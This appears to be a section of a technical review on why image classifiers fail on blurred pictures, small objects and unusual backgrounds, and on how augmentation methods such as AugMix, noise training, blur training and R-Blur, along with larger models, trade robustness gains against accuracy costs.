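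To link the factors to mistakes, the researchers used an error ratio:

error ratio = (error rate on pictures with the factor) / (error rate on all pictures)

The ratio for a factor is the model's error rate on pictures with that factor divided by its error rate on all pictures. This equals the factor's share of the mistakes divided by its share of all pictures. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and 50 of the 1,000 show a small object. If the model gets 20 of those 50 wrong, the ratio is 40% / 20%, or 2. Small objects make up 10% of the mistakes and 5% of the pictures, which also gives 2. A ratio of 1 means that the factor is as common among the mistakes as among all pictures.

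A vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 84% had an error rate of about 33% on pictures distinguished by texture, subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class) or objects hidden behind others. These error rates were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate of 16%. The pattern was much the same across 2,200 models, whatever their design or training. Pictures with several prominent objects were also harder than average, as the experiments on clutter would predict.

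Background was not among the hard factors, which seems to contradict the experiments with exchanged backgrounds. Much of this is explained by the definition, which counts a whippet on a different lawn from the prototypes as having a different background, although the new lawn is just as typical of dogs. A very common factor also can't have a high ratio. If 71% of pictures have it, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.71, or about 1.4, even if every mistake falls on those pictures. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only the factor closest to the annotator's written description of each picture, but background was still the main factor in 14,743 pictures.

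For the same vision transformer, the ratio for "smaller" was higher among birds (2.7), vehicles (2.3) and furniture (2.1) than overall. Some of the highest ratios are less reliable. Among dogs, ResNet-50 had a ratio of 4.6 both for several objects and for objects hidden by a person. But those were the main factors in only 41 and 60 pictures across all classes, so very few can have been dogs. The equal ratios suggest that ResNet-50 got all of those dogs wrong, because the ratio then reaches its maximum, 1 divided by the error rate for dogs.

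A high ratio doesn't prove that the factor caused the mistakes. Factors occur together, for instance when an object that fills the frame is also cut off at the edge, so the ratio for one can reflect the effect of the other. Wrong labels are another possible cause. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original labels against a later re-annotation, the labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models were least accurate. Partly hidden objects are harder for annotators to identify too, and if they mislabel one, a network that names it correctly counts as wrong. Only one person annotated each picture, and the prototypes were chosen using ResNet-50, so "different" partly means different from the images that were easiest for that network.

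To prove that a factor causes mistakes, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the picture the same, as in the experiments that moved an object to a new background. ImageNet-X is more useful for choosing which factors to test, but only among those still present after the pictures were selected. It can't show how much harm severe blur or very small objects do, because so few such pictures reached the validation set.

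### What filtering does to web collections

Web collections such as LAION use the captions that come with pictures instead of annotators. The pictures still reflect photographers' choices, and software filters do part of the annotators' job. A common filter keeps a picture and its caption only if an existing CLIP model scores them as a good match. The filter can remove blurred pictures without measuring sharpness. If a picture captioned "our whippet at the beach" is too blurred for CLIP to recognise the whippet, it matches the caption less well and is more likely to be removed. The sand may still match the caption, so the filter could also favour pictures whose surroundings fit the words. Both effects are inferences from how the filter works.

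Another common filter removes images below a minimum size, but it keeps large images in which the object is small. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide passes even if the dog in it is only 100 pixels long.

Li and colleagues' search of LAION showed that blurred pictures get through filtering, but how many probably depends on the filter. In the CounterAnimal tests, models trained on strictly filtered collections had a smaller background gap. But the collections also differed in their sources, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering reduced the dependence on backgrounds. A direct test would be to train the same model on one pool of pictures with and without each filter, then compare its accuracy on blurred photographs, small objects and unusual backgrounds.

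## Which changes in training help, and how far the gains carry over

Researchers who can't replace a set of carefully selected photographs can still alter the pictures before training on them. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes this method, called augmentation, as a dominant approach to degraded images. Augmentation takes little work because the altered pictures keep their labels. But a network that improves on one kind of damage may not improve on others, and it may become less accurate on ordinary photographs.

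### AugMix, step by step

AugMix, one of the two methods in the test on blurry Flickr photographs, includes no blurring operation, yet it makes networks better at classifying blurred pictures. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each altered picture in four steps:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or sliding it sideways, and apply them one after another.
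2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, to get three altered copies.
3. Average the copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend the result with the original in a random proportion.

A long chain of operations can distort a picture badly, and averaging and blending keep the result recognisable. The program makes two such versions of every training picture. It then adds a penalty to the loss if the network's probabilities differ between the original and the two versions. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three sets of probabilities and M for their average,

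penalty = [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3

KL(p, M) = the sum, over all classes, of p × ln(p / M)

Suppose the network gives "whippet" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the three pictures, and "Italian greyhound" the rest. The average for "whippet" is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.14. If all three probabilities were 0.6, the penalty would be zero even if the dog were an Italian greyhound, because only the ordinary loss on the original picture uses the correct label.

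These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, as corruption errors in per cent, with the plain error rate on clean images in the last column:

| Training | Defocus | Frosted glass | Motion | Zoom blur | Mean of all 15 | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 80.6 | 23.9 |
| AugMix | 70 | 80 | 66 | 66 | 68.4 | 22.4 |
| AugMix and stylised pictures | 69 | 77 | 63 | 72 | 64.9 | 25.2 |

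AugMix reduced error under all four blurs and on clean pictures, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with the baseline in the AugMix paper, error fell by 12 points under defocus and 18 under motion blur. Compared with the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, which had the same clean error as that baseline, it fell by 5 and 12 points. The AugMix model trained for 180 passes through the data, so longer training may explain some of the improvement on clean pictures.

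The stylised pictures in the last row are training images that a program repainted in the style of other images. Adding them lowered the average corruption error over all 15 degradations, but raised the corruption error under zoom blur by 6 points and the error on clean images by almost 3.

Most of AugMix's benefit seems to come from the variety of its alterations. On degraded versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations reduced it to 17.0%, mixing the chains then brought it down to 13.1%, and the penalty lowered it further to 11.2%.

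AugMix also made predictions steadier under small changes of scale, the only part of these tests that concerns framing. The predicted label flipped 33% as often as AlexNet's, compared with 49% after ordinary training. For backgrounds, AugMix has no obvious way to reduce a network's reliance on the grass around a whippet, because it rotates the grass and the dog together.

### Why training on noise helps with some blurs and hurts under fog

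Adding random noise to the training pictures also makes networks better at classifying some blurred pictures. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by spatial frequency. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, in large shapes and gradual changes of brightness. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail long before it hides large shapes. A network trained on noisy pictures therefore learns to rely more on coarse patterns.

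Blur mainly removes the fine detail that such a network has learned not to rely on. Fog and low contrast mainly change the coarse patterns, so they should harm the same network more than an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues also tested this explanation more directly by training and testing a network on pictures with the high frequencies filtered out. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. AutoAugment, in the last column, applies a varied mix of operations that a search program chose for accuracy on clean pictures.

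| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Fine detail removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.23 | 74.25 | 70.82 | 77.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.92 | 69.56 | 48.97 | 57.98 |
| Defocus | 50.23 | 52.94 | 58.03 | 54.14 |
| Frosted glass | 41.87 | 52.17 | 60.00 | 50.73 |
| Zoom blur | 36.63 | 36.53 | 41.77 | 33.98 |
| Fog | 57.15 | 47.36 | 40.31 | 65.34 |
| Low contrast | 44.49 | 35.78 | 34.73 | 56.56 |

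Training on noise improved accuracy most on noisy pictures, clearly on those with frosted-glass blur and slightly on defocused ones. It did not help with zoom blur, and it lowered accuracy by about 10 points under fog. The filter's results fit the explanation even better, since accuracy rose under every blur in the table and fell under fog and low contrast. Accuracy also fell by 5.4 points on clean pictures, because fine detail helps to classify them. In another test, networks that received only high frequencies, which people can barely see, still classified about half of the ImageNet pictures correctly.

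To compare degradations, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each one lies at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = (energy of the change at high frequencies) / (energy of the whole change)

where the change is the degraded picture minus the original. On CIFAR-10, training on noise tended to help more when this share was higher.

Frequency doesn't fully predict which training will help, though. Gaussian blur and motion blur both remove fine detail, but on CIFAR-10, training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1% and lowered it under motion blur from 80.8% to 77.2%. When the researchers trained a network on noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog, accuracy under the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the picture's content.

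The pattern may also differ between models. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design.

AutoAugment avoided the losses under fog and low contrast, and Yin and colleagues conclude that varied alterations are safer than a single kind. But AutoAugment still lowered accuracy under zoom blur by 2.7 points.

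### How closely the training must resemble the test

Training on many kinds of image degradation helps more with some unseen kinds than with others. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on nearly all the degradations in their set, then tested them on one they had left out. Accuracy under defocus rose from 84.6% to 95.0%, but accuracy under fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. The set includes Gaussian blur and zoom blur, which are similar to defocus, but nothing that similar to fog.

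Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned this idea of resemblance into a number. They describe an alteration t by how it changes a network's internal features on average:

f(t) = the average, over many pictures x, of (features of t(x) − features of x)

They then measure how close the training alterations come to a given degradation c:

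distance = the smallest value, over sampled training alterations a, of | f(a) − average f(c) |

The formula uses the smallest distance because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. Networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random very bright or dark pixels) kept a low error rate under impulse noise until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

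Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 degradations, ranking the combinations by their distance to the degradation agreed well with ranking them by the networks' error on it (a rank correlation above 0.6). Sliding the picture sideways reduced the distance to motion blur, which helps explain AugMix's results. If AugMix averages a picture with copies moved by 3 and 6 pixels, each point of light becomes three points in a row, a crude form of motion blur. So blur isn't entirely new to the network even when training leaves out every blurring operation.

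If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on damage that looks different. To test this, the researchers made 30 new degradations and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strength of these ten so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows average error rates in per cent, and how many percentage points each method improved on ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random square patches.

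| Training | ImageNet-C | New set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new set and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth. The gains that make up the average also vary widely. The combination in the last row lowered the error by 31 points under one new kind of noise, but by only about 2 under another degradation that scatters sparkles over the picture.

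The ten new degradations for ImageNet don't include a blur, but the CIFAR-10 version has one. On that blur, AugMix cut the error rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 12.8%. Like the frequency results, this suggests that training on noise is an unreliable remedy for blur, though it is only one blur tested on tiny pictures.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why Hendrycks and Taori reached different conclusions about real photographs, but they did not test this on real photographs.

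### How many blurred pictures a network needs

The most direct remedy is to add blurred pictures to the training set, which restored most of VGG-16's lost accuracy in tests by Vasiljevic and colleagues. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues asked how many blurred pictures are needed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian blur applied to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, and repeated each experiment ten times.

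Under the strongest blur (σ = 2 pixels), a network trained only on sharp pictures was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Blurring 10–20% of the training pictures raised accuracy above 80%, and blurring a larger share added little. This matches Mintun and colleagues' finding that a few similar examples are enough.

The blur was strong for pictures of this size. A spread of 2 pixels is 6% of the width of a 32-pixel picture, compared with about 1% of the shorter side for the disk of radius 8 in the VGG-16 tests. The recovery to 80% is therefore impressive, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, such as "ship" and "frog", which differ in outline and colour. Telling apart similar dog breeds, such as whippets and Italian greyhounds, would be much harder through the same blur.

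The test also used the same type and strength of blur as the training, so it doesn't show whether the network would tolerate camera shake or a wider blur. The researchers report little loss of accuracy on clean pictures when 10% of the training set was blurred. With larger shares, accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 92% for the mildest blur but fell substantially for the two stronger ones. Blurring a small share of the pictures therefore takes fewer resources and risks less accuracy on clean pictures than blurring a large share, at least when the camera's blur is known in advance.

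### Blurring away from a fixation point

People see sharply only in a small region around the point they are looking at, the fixation point. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, imitated this with a method they call R-Blur. It adds random noise to a picture, then blurs it and weakens its colours more and more with distance from a chosen point (x₀, y₀). For a picture of width W,

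distance of a pixel = max(|x − x₀|, |y − y₀|) / W

spread of the blur, σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − acuity)

where acuity stands for how sharply a person would see at that distance. In the largest version, σ reaches about 11 pixels. Training uses random fixation points. In testing, a second network predicts five points where a person would probably look, and the classifier averages its outputs over them.

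On ImageNet, R-Blur raised a ResNet's average accuracy under 17 common degradations from 33.6% to 39.0%, but lowered it on clean pictures from 70.3% to 60.5%. The network would make fewer mistakes overall only if at least about two thirds of the pictures were as badly degraded as those in the test, so R-Blur would do more harm than good on most collections. Training on deliberate attacks helped even less, raising accuracy under common degradations by only 0.6 points while lowering it on clean pictures by 9.

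When Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's parts one at a time, they found that the noise contributed most to its gain, followed by the varying blur. Blurring the whole picture evenly helped very little. These comparisons measured resistance to attacks on a ten-class dataset, so the order could differ for ordinary blur.

Better fixation points might reduce the loss of accuracy. When the researchers tried 49 fixation points for each picture and counted the picture as correct if any of them gave the right label, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures rose by about 10 percentage points. But this method, like choosing the best of 324 crops, relies on already knowing the right label.

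### When removing one cue strengthens another

Training on random backgrounds nearly closed the background gap in ImageNet-9, but a photograph usually contains several cues that a network can misuse. In ImageNet's volleyball class, for example, a network can predict the label from either the setting or an accompanying object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a network's reliance on one such cue can increase its reliance on another.

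To study this, they made UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in two classes that differ in body type. Every picture also has a label for its background and for a second object beside the car. The training set has 4,000 pictures per class, and the validation and test sets have 500 pictures each. The two classes are equally common, but backgrounds and accompanying objects are unevenly distributed between them, so a network can use either as a shortcut. With separate labels for each cue, researchers can see whether a network that has stopped using the background now depends more on the object. (With 500 test pictures, an accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so small shifts could be chance.)

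One possible cause is the loss function. In ordinary training, each picture pushes up the score of its correct class with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the background alone brings p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the network learns little else from the picture. If researchers randomise the background, p starts at 0.5 and the push is ten times as strong. This push strengthens every feature that goes with the label, including both the shape of the car and the accompanying object.

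This mechanism is plausible but not established. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when the effect occurs, and that edits such as replacing the background cover only some of the shortcuts in real data. Relying less on one shortcut also doesn't always make a model rely more on another. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that combining a weak shortcut with a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one, but leaves the interaction as an open question.

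Li and colleagues report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces several shortcuts without strengthening others. This is hard to check for cues that the test doesn't cover. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, so it may still be using an unknown one. A small background gap therefore doesn't prove that a classifier recognises the object.

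Blur itself can serve to discourage a cue. Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBlur*, trained a ResNet-50 to grade diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They added copies blurred so heavily that the blood vessels disappeared, and trained the network to give all five grades the same probability on those copies:

penalty = the average, over the five grades, of (probability − 0.2)²

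The network scored an average of 82.6% on two types of camera it had not been trained on, the best result among the methods compared. According to the paper, the blurred copies make the network discard high-frequency features. But heavy blur removes high frequencies, so the penalty must mostly discourage the use of what remains, such as overall colour and brightness. It would do little to stop the network from relying on a small watermark. This training also doesn't help the network classify blurred photographs, since it teaches the network to be undecided about them.

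### Larger models and more data

Enlarging a model or its training set doesn't involve imitating any particular kind of damage, so the benefits might carry over more evenly. Mintun and colleagues tested several networks that don't depend mainly on augmentation. One of them, a large ResNeXt-101 first trained on weakly labelled pictures, had an error rate of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new set. These rates were 20.0 and 18.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the larger network kept over 90% of its advantage on the new set, compared with 55% for DeepAugment and AugMix combined.

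Those two networks differ in size and training data, and the ResNeXt probably makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures too. In a closer comparison, Noisy Student, a more elaborate training procedure that includes augmentation, lowered the error of EfficientNet-B0 by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 points on the new set.

More recent tests suggest that larger models handle backgrounds and small objects better but still make mistakes. In Agarwal and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a larger CLIP model handled new backgrounds better, but still got most pictures wrong when the objects also changed size. In Vohra and Xu's 2026 tests, closer views helped the stronger Claude model nearly as much as the weaker one.

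There is less evidence on whether scale helps with blur, and in the 2026 tests on microscope images, the more accurate networks tolerated blur no better than the others. More data of the same kind may not help much with backgrounds either, since extra LAION pairs barely narrowed CLIP's gap on CounterAnimal. Most classifiers now start as large pretrained models that are then trained briefly on a smaller dataset, and *Navigating Shortcuts* says it is unclear how best to remove shortcuts in that case.

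### Gains and costs side by side

The gains below come from different networks and test sets, so they can't be compared between rows. The last row is about the camera, which may be easier to change than the training. Figures are percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Factor helped | Measured gain | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Blur, noise, small changes of scale | Corruption error from 82% to 70% under defocus and from 84% to 66% under motion blur | None on clean ImageNet pictures; about 40% of the average gain is lost on unfamiliar damage |
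| Training on noise | Noise, frosted glass | 24.6 under noise, 10.3 under frosted glass, 2.7 under defocus | 9.8 under fog, 8.7 under low contrast, 2.0 on clean pictures |
| Removing fine detail from every picture | Blur | 7.8 under defocus, 18.1 under frosted glass, 5.1 under zoom blur | 16.8 under fog, 5.4 on clean pictures |
| Blurring 10–20% of training pictures | Blur of the same type and strength | From about 20% to above 80% on CIFAR-10 | Small on clean pictures at 10%, much larger when most pictures are blurred |
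| Fine-tuning on sharp and defocused pictures | Defocus, camera shake | Top-5 accuracy from 61.0% to 87.0% at radius 8 | 2.7 under horizontal motion blur, 0.3 on sharp pictures |
| OpticsAugment | Blur from lenses | 21.7 on ImageNet-100 | 1.8 on clean pictures |
| R-Blur | A mixture of common degradations | 5.4 | 9.8 on clean pictures |
| Training on random backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds | 18.0 on random backgrounds | 12.7 on original photographs; possibly more reliance on other cues |
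| Larger test input with retrained last layers | Apparent size | From 77.0% to 79.0% for ResNet-50 | More computation; enlarging also widens any blur |
| Larger CLIP model | Backgrounds, apparent size | 6.5 on new backgrounds, 5.4 when size changes too | More computation |
| Choosing among several camera exposures | Bad exposure | From 49.0% to 87.9% for CLIP | Several photographs of a scene that stays still |
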